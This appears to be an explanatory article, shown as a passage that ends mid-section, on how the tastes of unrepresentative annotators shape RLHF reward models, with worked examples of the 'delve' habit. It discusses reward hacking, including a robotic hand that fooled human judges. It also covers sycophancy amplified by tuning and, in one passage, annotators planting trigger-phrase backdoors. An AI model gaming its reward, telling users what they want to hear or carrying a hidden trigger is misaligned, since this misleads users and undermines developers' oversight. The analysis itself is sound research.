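# How the preferences of unrepresentative annotators enter a reward model and are exploited in RLHF

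## How human comparisons become a reward, and what counts as hacking it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgments. Annotators, usually paid contractors, mark which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model until the reward model scores its answers highly. There are far fewer annotators than users, so a taste peculiar to a small group can end up in the answers everyone gets.

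This possibility came to public attention in 2024 because ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, seemed to use the word "delve" far more than people do. The journalist Alex Hern suggested an explanation, which Willison relayed in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*: companies send annotation work to countries such as Nigeria, where formal English has a slightly different vocabulary, and the annotators may have voted for the words they liked. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) lists human feedback as one possible cause, along with the choice of algorithm and the sampling settings. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) ties the habit to human feedback but leaves open whether the annotators' background or the task itself explains their votes.

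### From votes to a score

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. OpenAI said at ChatGPT's launch that it had used the same methods, with slight differences in data collection. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by contractors, which gave them a base policy ("policy" is the field's word for the model being tuned). They then took about 33,000 prompts, drew several answers to each from their models, and asked about 40 contractors to rank them, four to nine at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. To save money, they had only one contractor judge most comparisons. When two contractors judged the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time.

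A comparison records which answer an annotator preferred, but not why. Suppose an annotator compares two answers about the causes of the First World War and prefers the one that promises to "delve into" the subject and gets a date right that the other gets wrong. The record is the same whether the annotator chose it for the date or for the phrase. Some interfaces collect more information. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes one from the AI company Anthropic with an eight-point scale for the strength of the preference and room for notes. But the developers still reduced the scale to a binary signal before training. Over thousands of records, a reward model can partly separate the effect of correct dates from the effect of phrases like "delve into", since the two do not always occur together. Where they mostly do, the model could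 learn to reward either one and still fit the data.

To turn wins into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which says that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the difference is zero, the two answers are equally likely to win. The higher-scoring answer wins 55% of the time with a difference of 0.2, 73% with a difference of 1, and 95% with a difference of 3. The absolute level of the scores is meaningless, because adding the same constant to all of them changes no prediction.

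The reward model itself is normally a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Its parameters $\theta$ start out knowing nothing about the annotators, and training adjusts them to make this loss small, averaged over the preference data:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer annotators preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The loss is near zero when the model scores $y_w$ far above $y_l$, and it grows steadily as the model scores $y_l$ further above $y_w$. If annotators choose the answer with "delve" in 55% of pairs that are otherwise alike, the loss is lowest when "delve" adds 0.2 to the reward. This 0.2 is a reward gap, which is the average reward of answers with some feature minus the average reward of answers without it.

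The reward depends only on the prompt and the answer, so the formula treats the votes of forty annotators as though one person had cast them all. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) list this aggregation as a concern because it hides whose values the model reflects. They also point out that developers had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, while the finished chatbots received heavy scrutiny.

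### Tuning against the score

With the reward model fixed, the developer tunes the policy $\pi$. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would drag the model a long way from ordinary language in search of points, so developers subtract a penalty for leaving the base policy $\pi_0$:

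$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the tuned and base policies behave identically, and it grows quickly when the tuned policy favours answers that the base policy would almost never give. The number $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure, and a larger $\beta$ gives the penalty less weight. (Many papers, and Lambert, use $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, which is $1/\beta$ here, so their large $\beta$ means gentle tuning.) Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

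Best-of-N sampling is another way to use a reward model. The developer draws N answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy's weights. The method is simple, and it usually keeps the output closer to the base policy than reinforcement learning does.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. The objective above has an exact solution,

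$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. One can turn the equation round and read the reward off the policy: up to a constant, it is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$. Put that into the Bradley–Terry formula, and $Z(x)$ cancels, because only differences matter. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and the preference data and nothing else. The annotators' tastes therefore reach the policy in one step, with no intermediate scorer for anyone to inspect separately. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, left open how over-optimisation would show up in it. Lambert's verdict is that such methods remain prone to the problem, though the trade-off is easier to manage.

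Current practice is more complicated than this outline. Leading models go through many rounds of tuning, and RLHF is now only one part of the process. Some rounds instead reward mathematics or code that can be checked for correctness. According to Lambert, RLHF is largely the part that shapes style, so it is a reasonable place to look for the source of a verbal habit. Developers also use AI models as judges in place of some annotators, and outsiders do not know how much of the feedback comes from each in the latest systems.

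### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning high reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people judged flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the viewers and the object, which looked like progress in a flat image, so the viewers approved even though the hand was nowhere near the object.

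The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually given as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Reward and quality are correlated among the answers that annotators compared. Tuning then searches for whatever raises the reward, and some of the changes it finds don't improve quality. Typically, quality improves for a while and then declines, while the reward keeps rising. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy does get better at what the developer measures, but the measure was flawed from the start.

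Early chat models showed symptoms such as stock phrases ("Certainly!") and constant apology. Lambert calls it an open question which training errors cause them. For annotator tastes, it helps to separate three gaps, which roughly follow Casper and colleagues' division of RLHF's problems into problems with the feedback, the reward model and the policy.

The sampling gap is the difference between the preferences of the annotator pool and those of the target population, the people the model is supposed to serve. If Hern is right, "delve" is an example. The investor Paul Graham had suggested that the word was a sign of bad writing, and Nigerians on Twitter took offence. A reward model that captured the Nigerian taste perfectly would still be wrong for Graham. Ouyang and colleagues measured something close to this gap by splitting their contractors into five groups, training reward models on four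 and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. The loss is small, but all five groups had passed the same screening test for the same employer, so the result is weak evidence about users at large.

The fitting gap lies between the annotator pool and the reward model. For instance, a policy may learn that repeating certain rare word fragments raises its score because of an accident in the reward model's training, although no annotator liked them. In a 2022 Anthropic experiment that Lambert describes, researchers split one set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and tuned a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Both halves came from the same pool, so differences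 between annotators and the public cannot explain the divergence.

Overshoot is the gap between what the pool likes and what the policy ends up doing. It can occur even when the reward model predicts every vote correctly, because the reward applies to one answer at a time. An annotator who slightly prefers "delve" in a single answer may well be tired of it by the tenth, but no comparison in the data covers repetition across answers. Each answer scores slightly higher with the word in it, so tuning raises the word's frequency in all of them.

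InstructGPT's hedging is a plausible case. Ouyang and colleagues had told their contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, the tuned model mentioned the cannonball's density and said there was no way to predict the result accurately, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. The researchers suspect that the contractors tended to favour hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. The fitting gap may also have contributed. Perhaps the contractors would have marked the pumpkin answer down and the reward model failed to predict this. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice. Most of the comparisons involved answers from before the reinforcement learning stage, so the reward model had been trained on few of the heavily tuned answers it later scored.

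### Whose preferences the reward stands for

One objection to calling this hacking is that the model produces what OpenAI's annotators said they liked, and the complaints come from people who weren't asked. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* lends this objection some support. It notes that feedback workers typically live in the Global South, while criticism of "delve" has come mostly from the Global North. It also suggests that the overuse might be ordinary language change between generations, but faster, with models spreading younger people's preferences.

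For the sampling gap, the objection succeeds if the reward is meant to represent the pool's own preferences. That was more or less the stated aim for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues set out to show that the method could align a model to a particular group for a particular application, and they said they were not claiming that their contractors were the right group. By that standard, a model whose outputs are full of words the contractors like is a success. The developer of a general-release chatbot, however, uses annotators as stand-ins for users, assuming that choices made in a controlled setting match what users will want. Reward that a policy earns from a quirk of the annotators then does nothing for users, so it fits the definition of reward hacking.

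Someone has to choose the target population before the sampling gap can be called a fault, and more data can't settle that choice. Even for InstructGPT, the target could be the contractors, the researchers who wrote their instructions, the customers who supplied the prompts, those customers' users, or members of the public who are affected by the model but never use it. Ouyang and colleagues concede that no system can match everyone's preferences at once.

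Overshoot does not depend on whose preferences are the standard. Even if only the annotators' preferences count, wherever they are from, we can test for overshoot by showing them fifty answers from the tuned model side by side. If they would rather see "delve" in five of them than in forty, the policy has failed by their standard, and it did so by collecting the reward their votes created. If they are content with forty, there is no overshoot. The fitting gap is also a failure by the annotators' standard, because the reward there reflects something they never preferred.

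One could reserve the word "hacking" for these last two cases and call the sampling gap bias, but the label matters less than the difference in remedies. Recruiting a broader pool of annotators doesn't stop a policy from over-optimizing the reward, and optimizing less strongly still leaves a reward based on unrepresentative annotators' preferences.

### Bias, noise and poisoning

Unrepresentative annotation differs from two other problems that are also called bad preference data, because an unrepresentative annotator can be careful, honest and consistent.

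Random mistakes by careless annotators do limited harm. Suppose annotators prefer answers with a certain word 70% of the time, but one vote in five goes to the wrong answer by mistake. The recorded share is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, and the reward gap falls from 0.85 to 0.49. The recorded preference is weaker, but its direction stays the same as long as fewer than half the votes are mistakes, and collecting more comparisons makes it easier to detect. If the pool of annotators is unrepresentative, however, more comparisons only give the reward model a more precise estimate of that pool's preferences.

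In practice, however, careless errors often follow a pattern. Casper and colleagues note that employers often pay per example, which encourages annotators to cut corners, and that mistakes can be correlated across people. If everyone in a hurry picks the answer that sounds more learned, the errors add up in one direction and the reward model learns them as if they were a real preference. If hurried readers of any nationality take "delve" as a mark of quality, Hern's explanation fails, and a pool with a perfect demographic balance would have produced much the same reward.

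Malicious annotators can use their preference choices to plant a behaviour in the model. In the scenario that Casper and colleagues describe, an annotator prefers the harmful answer whenever a chosen trigger phrase appears, and the finished model behaves normally until someone uses the phrase. They considered it unclear how feasible this was in RLHF, although similar attacks on instruction tuning, where a model learns by imitating example answers, had worked with very few poisoned examples. Unlike poisoning, unrepresentative taste can skew the data without secrecy or a plan, and its effect is spread thinly over the whole dataset.

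Employers usually control quality by checking whether annotators agree with one another or with the researchers, and dropping those who do not. Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors partly for agreement with the researchers' own labels, which Casper and colleagues see as a clear selection effect. This kind of check removes people who click at random, but it doesn't detect an unusual taste that the pool shares, and it may exclude the few annotators who would have voted against that taste.

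## Theory: how a group's liking becomes a reward and then a habit

Suppose two groups of readers compare pairs of answers that differ only in that one contains the word "delve". Members of group A choose the answer with "delve" 60% of the time, and members of group B choose it 48% of the time. Group A makes up 80% of the annotator pool but only 10% of the target population.

The pool as a whole then chooses the word in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 48% = 57.6% of comparisons. The target population would choose it in 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 48% = 49.2%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of $p$ corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the two gaps are

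$$\ln\frac{0.576}{0.424} = 0.306 \;\;\text{(pool)}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.492}{0.508} = -0.032 \;\;\text{(target population)}.$$

A reward model that fits the pool's votes perfectly adds 0.306 to the score of any answer with the word. A model fitted to the target population's votes would subtract 0.032, so the sign is wrong even though every annotator was honest and careful.

The sign of the word's reward depends on group A's share of the votes. If that share is $a$, the word wins 48% + 12% × $a$ of the time, which exceeds 50% when $a$ exceeds one sixth. A randomly recruited pool can exceed that share by chance. If a developer drew 40 annotators at random from the target population (InstructGPT had about 40) and each cast the same number of votes, seven or more would come from group A about one time in ten, and the word would earn a positive reward. The resulting reward gap is usually small.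 Seven members of group A out of 40 produce a gap of only 0.004, while a gap of 0.306 requires a pool as lopsided as the one in the example.

### From a reward to a habit

The developer now tunes the policy for high reward, minus a penalty for leaving the base policy. The best policy under that objective is the one DPO relies on, which reweights the base policy by the exponential of the reward: $\pi^* = \pi_0\,e^{\beta r}/Z$, where $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base policy's answers. To see why it is the best, take logarithms, which gives $\beta r = \ln(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \ln Z$. Put this in place of the reward in the objective, and for any policy $\pi$ the terms regroup as

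$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty for differing from $\pi^*$ and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Researchers call this reweighting an exponential tilt. In the example, it multiplies the odds that an answer contains the word by $e^{0.306\beta}$. If the base policy uses the word in 1% of its answers, the odds are 1 to 99. With β = 10, the pool's reward multiplies those odds by about 21, and the tuned model uses the word in about 18% of its answers. The target population's reward would have multiplied the odds by 0.73 and cut the word's use to about 0.7% of answers.

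| Optimisation pressure β | Answers with the word, pool's reward | Answers with the word, target population's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.97% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 0.85% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.73% |
| 15 | 50% | 0.62% |
| 20 | 82% | 0.53% |

The table still holds if other features, such as accuracy and length, also affect the reward, as long as they vary independently of the word. Their effects then cancel out of the odds.

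A developer who tested the β = 10 model on the target population would probably miss the problem. If nothing else had changed, members of that population would pick the tuned model's answer over the base policy's 49.9% of the time when shown one answer from each. In most pairs, the word doesn't appear in just one of the answers, and when it does, people barely mind it. They complain about seeing it in every fifth or sixth answer, and a comparison of single answers can't show them how often it appears.

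In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, the size of the reward gap doesn't matter. If only the word affects the reward, a developer who draws 16 answers keeps one with the word whenever at least one of the 16 has it. The chance of that is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, about 15%, whether the gap is 0.0001 or 0.306, because any gap in the word's favor is enough to break a tie. With 64 draws, the chance is 47%. Under the target population's reward, a developer drawing 16 answers would keep one with the word only if all 16 contained it, which would almost never happen.

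Real rewards depend on much besides one word, so the size of the gap matters again. If the rest of the reward is independent of the word and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.306 raises the word's frequency from 1% to only about 1.7% under best-of-16.

### Any feature, not only a word

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general case. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user seems to believe even when it is false. But their first theorem covers any bounded measure $g$ of an answer, such as a 1 for containing "delve" and a 0 for not containing it. Tuning to the optimum changes the average of $g$ by exactly

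$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

The covariance is positive when the base policy's answers with more of the feature tend to have a higher $e^{\beta r}$. If the feature is either present or absent, and a fraction $p$ of the base policy's answers have it, the covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among answers with and without the feature. Tuning makes the feature more common if $m_1$ is larger and less common if $m_0$ is larger. In the two-group example, dividing the covariance by the overall average of $e^{\beta r}$ gives 0.01 × 0.99 × 20.4 / 1.204, which is the rise of 17 percentage points from 1% to 18%.

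The factor $p(1-p)$ is zero when the base policy never shows the feature. In this model, tuning can amplify an existing habit but cannot create one, so a word the base policy never uses stays unused whatever the annotators think of it.

When β is small, the change is approximately β times the covariance of the feature with the reward, which for a yes-or-no feature is $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the reward gap. In the example, at β = 10, this approximation gives the right direction but far too small a rise, 3 points instead of the 17 given by the exact formula.

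Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N. Let $U$ be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Selection changes the average of $g$ by $N$ times the covariance of $g$ with $U^{N-1}$. With N = 16, the weight $U^{N-1}$ is 0.00003 for an answer in the middle of the range and 0.86 for one at the 99th percentile. A feature therefore spreads if it is common among the highest-scoring answers, regardless of how common it is among lower-scoring ones. The proof assumes that no two answers tie for the highest reward. The word-only example has such ties, so its 15% comes from counting draws and not from this formula.

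To connect the reward with the votes, they define a mixed-pair bias statistic. Take every pair in which one answer has the feature and the other lacks it, find the log-odds that annotators prefer the one with the feature, and average:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes exactly, $B$ equals the average reward gap. In the two-group example, every such pair has a win rate of 57.6%, so $B$ is 0.306. A developer could in principle compute $B$ from the preference data before any training.

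$B$ averages log-odds, however, which give very heavy weight to rare, lopsided losses. One of their counterexamples shows that annotators can prefer a feature in most comparisons while the reward model penalises it on average. Suppose, similarly, that "delve" suits 90% of the answers that use it, and those answers win 65% of the time. In the other 10% it is ridiculous, and those answers lose 999 times in 1,000. The word wins 58.5% of comparisons overall, more than in the two-group example, but the average gap is −0.13, so very gentle tuning would make the word rarer.

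That lasts only until β passes about 0.06, when the word starts to spread. By β = 10 it is in more than 80% of answers, because tuning drops the ridiculous uses and multiplies the suitable ones. Annotators' occasional strong dislike of a word does little to prevent its overuse if the reward model scores the good uses above the bad ones.

Extreme rewards can also make the word rarer. Suppose answers with the word all score 0.3, and answers without it score 0 except for one in a thousand that scores 3. The word has the higher average, and it stays more common than it was at the start until β reaches about 2.3. As β rises further, the rare answers that score 3 dominate, and the word disappears because none of them contains it. An auditor who knows only the average gap cannot be sure whether hard optimisation will make the word more or less common.

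In a last counterexample, Shapira and colleagues constructed votes on four answers that no Bradley–Terry model can fit. $B$ is +0.316, but the best-fitting reward has a gap of −0.066. They also prove that the gap has the same sign as $B$ when $B$ is large enough relative to the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

None of these proofs depends on what the feature means. The results on tuning and best-of-N hold for any bounded measure, and those on the mixed-pair statistic hold for any yes-or-no property, so they apply to words as well as to agreement. But the paper's evidence that real reward models have such a tilt covers only agreement.

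### Testing the tilt on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they told a language model to support the user in 64 answers and to correct the user in another 64. They then scored all 128 answers with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward, and this rate was similar for all three reward models.

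Next they split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement and ran best-of-N with a different language model. As N increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The same language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The direction of the best-of-N result is unsurprising, because the same reward model measured the tilt and then picked the winners. It is more informative that a tilt measured on answers written to instructions predicted the drift in answers that another model gave without those instructions. The 30–40% figure is less certain, because the two instructions changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the tilt may therefore be a preference for an encouraging style. The experiment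 also begins with finished reward models, so it tests how reward affects behaviour but cannot show whose votes produced the reward.

They suggest that annotators may favour answers that match their own beliefs, so a pool of annotators who share the user's misconception would reward agreement with it. They conjecture that this effect is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, but they have not tested this.

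### What pooled votes leave out

The two-group example counted every vote equally, however strongly the annotator felt. A word can win 57.6% of the time because every annotator slightly prefers it, or because 57.6% of them always choose it and the rest strongly dislike it. The preference data look the same in both cases, so the reward is the same.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the votes but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, their mood or the criterion they had in mind. The paper proves that a reward model fitted to such votes under the Bradley–Terry assumption, with unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly, ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average win rate against all the others.

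The Borda count can override a majority. Suppose annotators compare three openings of the same answer, "delve into", "explore" and "look at", and 51% prefer "explore" to "delve into". But "delve into" beats "look at" 90% of the time, while "explore" beats it only 55% of the time. The average win rates are 69.5% for "delve into" and 53% for "explore", so the reward model ranks "delve into" first although most annotators prefer "explore". The reward for a word therefore depends partly on which alternatives the developer included in the comparisons. An annotator who hates "delve" can also vote tactically, lowering its reward by voting against it even when the alternative is worse.

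Their main example concerns the strength of people's preferences. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the customers are well off, and including the information makes the chatbot one point less useful to a richer student and 20 points more useful to a poorer one. Including it adds 3.2 points of usefulness on average, but the customers vote 80 to 20 against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

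Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model trained on pooled votes still ranks answers by average usefulness if people's departures from the average opinion are independent and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer. That condition fails when one group loves a word that another hardly notices. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average usefulness from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data, so fitting the same anonymous votes more carefully is not a general solution.

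They found a real case in a public Anthropic preference dataset, where annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness votes and 25% for one trained on both without labels to separate them. The hidden difference here was in the instructions rather than the people, but a reward model that receives only prompts and answers cannot distinguish the two.

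Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much usefulness can be lost by pooling preferences. They define distortion as the highest average usefulness that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average usefulness of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means that users get a fifth of what was possible. They assume that the annotators are a random sample of the users, so any loss they find is in addition to the loss from an unrepresentative pool.

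In their model each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and votes by a personal Bradley–Terry rule, choosing an answer worth $u$ over one worth $v$ with probability $\sigma(s(u-v))$. The number $s$ measures how reliably votes follow values. (They write β for it, but it has nothing to do with optimisation pressure.) If each user votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

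which is about 1.08 for $s = 1$ and 5 for $s = 10$.

The loss arises because a vote can only go one way or the other, however much the voter cares. Take $s = 10$ and suppose 32% of users value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 68% value that answer at 0 and the rest at 0.1 each. The first group votes for its favourite almost every time, while the second votes against it 73% of the time. These votes cancel, so every pair of answers comes out at 50–50. The first group's favourite has an average value of 0.32, against 0.07 for each of the others, but single anonymous votes contain nothing that distinguishes it from them.

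Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF that seeks a policy no other permitted policy would beat in a vote, achieves this best possible guarantee. Without a limit on divergence from the base policy, the worst case for RLHF and DPO is at least about twice as bad when $s$ is large, and it may be even worse, since the proved upper bound grows with $s^2$. With a limit, their worst case can grow exponentially in $s$.

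The exponential case comes from a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model can give. Suppose annotators mostly compare answers *a* and *b* with a popular third answer *c*, and rarely with each other. A tiny minority loves *b*, while the large majority likes *c* best and slightly prefers *a* to *b*. With the right numbers, *b* wins slightly more often against *c* than *a* does, so it gets the higher reward, although *a* is far better for users on average. If the base policy almost never produces *c*, the model's answers are mostly *a* or *b*, and tuning shifts them toward *b*. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the compared answers come from the base policy.

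These are constructed worst cases. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measured distortion on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated vote per person. Under Nash learning, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28. A method given each person's group memberships reduced this to 1.08. A chatbot can give far more than four answers, but the result suggests that ordinary disagreement causes much less distortion than the bounds allow.

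### When tuning erases the minority

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that tuning can wipe out a minority's preferences even when the reward model represents everyone's votes exactly. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, the first has a slightly higher reward, and a policy tuned for reward with no penalty gives that answer every time.

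When tuning approaches this extreme, tiny changes in the pool can have large effects. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows this with two nearly tied groups, where moving a small fraction of the population from one to the other can switch the policy from always giving one answer to always giving the other. In the two-group example, the switch happens when one sixth of the pool's votes come from group A.

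The penalty prevents this total collapse, but it also carries over the base policy's bias toward some answers. For any two answers, the tuned odds are the base odds multiplied by $e^{\beta}$ raised to the reward difference. At β = 1 that multiplier equals the odds of the votes, so the tuned policy matches the votes only if the base policy was evenly divided. If the base policy gives one answer 99 times as often as the other and people are split evenly, the tuned policy stays at 99 to 1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse".

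The base policy's leaning against the word slows the word's rise as β increases. The pool chooses the word 57.6% of the time, but at β = 1 the tuned model uses it in only 1.4% of its answers. The model's rate reaches 57.6% at about β = 16 and passes 99% soon after β = 30. If the base policy had instead used the word in half its answers and the developer had tuned it at β = 100 on the target population's reward, the rate would have fallen to about 4%, although 49.2% of the population's choices favoured the word.

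Xiao and colleagues judge a model by how closely its answers match the votes, so an answer that 70% of people prefer should appear 70% of the time. This standard makes sense for a question like which drink to suggest, but it is a poor one for verbal habits, because someone who prefers "delve" in 57.6% of comparisons has not asked to read it in that share of answers. If two answers differed only in that word, perfect matching would produce far more overuse than the 18% in the example.

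Their evidence that collapse happens in practice is also weaker than the theory. They drew pairs of answers from two models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, and compared how likely the base policy was to give each one. In most pairs, one answer was far more likely than the other, while the reward models' preferences on the same pairs were much more even. But the probability of a text shrinks with every word, so two answers of different lengths nearly always have very unequal probabilities. The researchers also suspect that length explains the imbalance. A model may almost never produce one particular text and still often express the opinion in it.

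### Where the idealisations fail

The theory assumes that votes record real preferences, that the reward model learns them perfectly, and that tuning reaches the exact optimum. All of these assumptions fail to some degree.

When people have no opinion on a question, they still answer it by inventing a preference on the spot from whatever cues they have. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that much preference data consists of such answers. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency also leaned in particular directions, so it would not average out. Their data concern harm, but invented preferences seem at least as likely in judgments of word choice, since few people have settled views on "delve". Group A's 60%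 might then reflect a habit of voting under time pressure, in which case the reward would not reflect any group's preferences.

A reward model needs far fewer comparisons to learn the pool's taste than the target population's. About 170 comparisons of answers that differ only in the word are enough to distinguish the pool's 57.6% from an even split by two standard errors, while the target population's 49.2% would take about 15,600. With a representative pool, the sign of the word's reward would therefore depend partly on chance unless the dataset were very large. The reward model must also separate the word from everything that tends to come with it, and a network with limited capacity will do this imperfectly.

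Errors like these make over-optimisation possible. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, so they could check the true reward at every stage. The true reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, then levelled off or fell. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the same pattern in RLHF, in DPO and in selection methods such as best-of-N. It also reports Wolf and colleagues' finding that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

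Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data sets the limit. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the developer has $M$ comparisons, and tuning may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most $K$. The gain in true reward then cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2qM)\}},$$

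where $q$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With a small $K$, the policy cannot move far enough to reach the best answers. With a small $M$, nobody knows which answers are best, because the data reveal nothing about answers that no one compared. The sensible amount of tuning therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and anything beyond that risks chasing the reward model's errors.

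They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). The square root of the logarithm of $M$ explained 97–99% of the variation in the highest true reward that best-of-N achieved when the votes were noise-free, and about 95–96% when they were noisy. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth. Taken at face value, the law means that 500 times as many comparisons raise the highest true reward by only about 40%.

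The 18% in the two-group example depends heavily on tuning all the way to the exact optimum. If the rest of the reward varies with a standard deviation of 1, the optimum at β = 10 lies at a KL divergence of about 50, while the strongest selection in their experiment, best-of-8,192, reaches only about 8. Tuning to a divergence of 8 is equivalent to β = 4, and the word then appears in about 3.3% of answers. That is still more than triple the base rate, but a gap of 0.306 produces a rate of 18% only if tuning goes very far or if the reward varies little for other reasons.

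A single gold model has no groups and no unrepresentative members, so these experiments measure errors in learning the annotators' preferences but not errors in choosing the annotators. Reducing the first kind of error can worsen the effects of the second. Suppose a developer follows the advice of Aouad and colleagues and sets the divergence to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With 600 comparisons from the lopsided pool and the same spread of rewards, the word appears in about 2.9% of answers. With 300,000 comparisons from the same pool, the developer can safely tune harder, as judged by the pool's preferences, and the word's share rises to about 4.5%.

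## Surveys: who the annotators are and how groups differ in what they prefer

The damage done by an unrepresentative pool depends on how much its makeup differs from the target population's and on how differently the groups vote. With two groups, the error is the product of the two:

$$p_{\text{pool}} - p_{\text{target}} = (a_{\text{pool}} - a_{\text{target}})\,(p_A - p_B).$$

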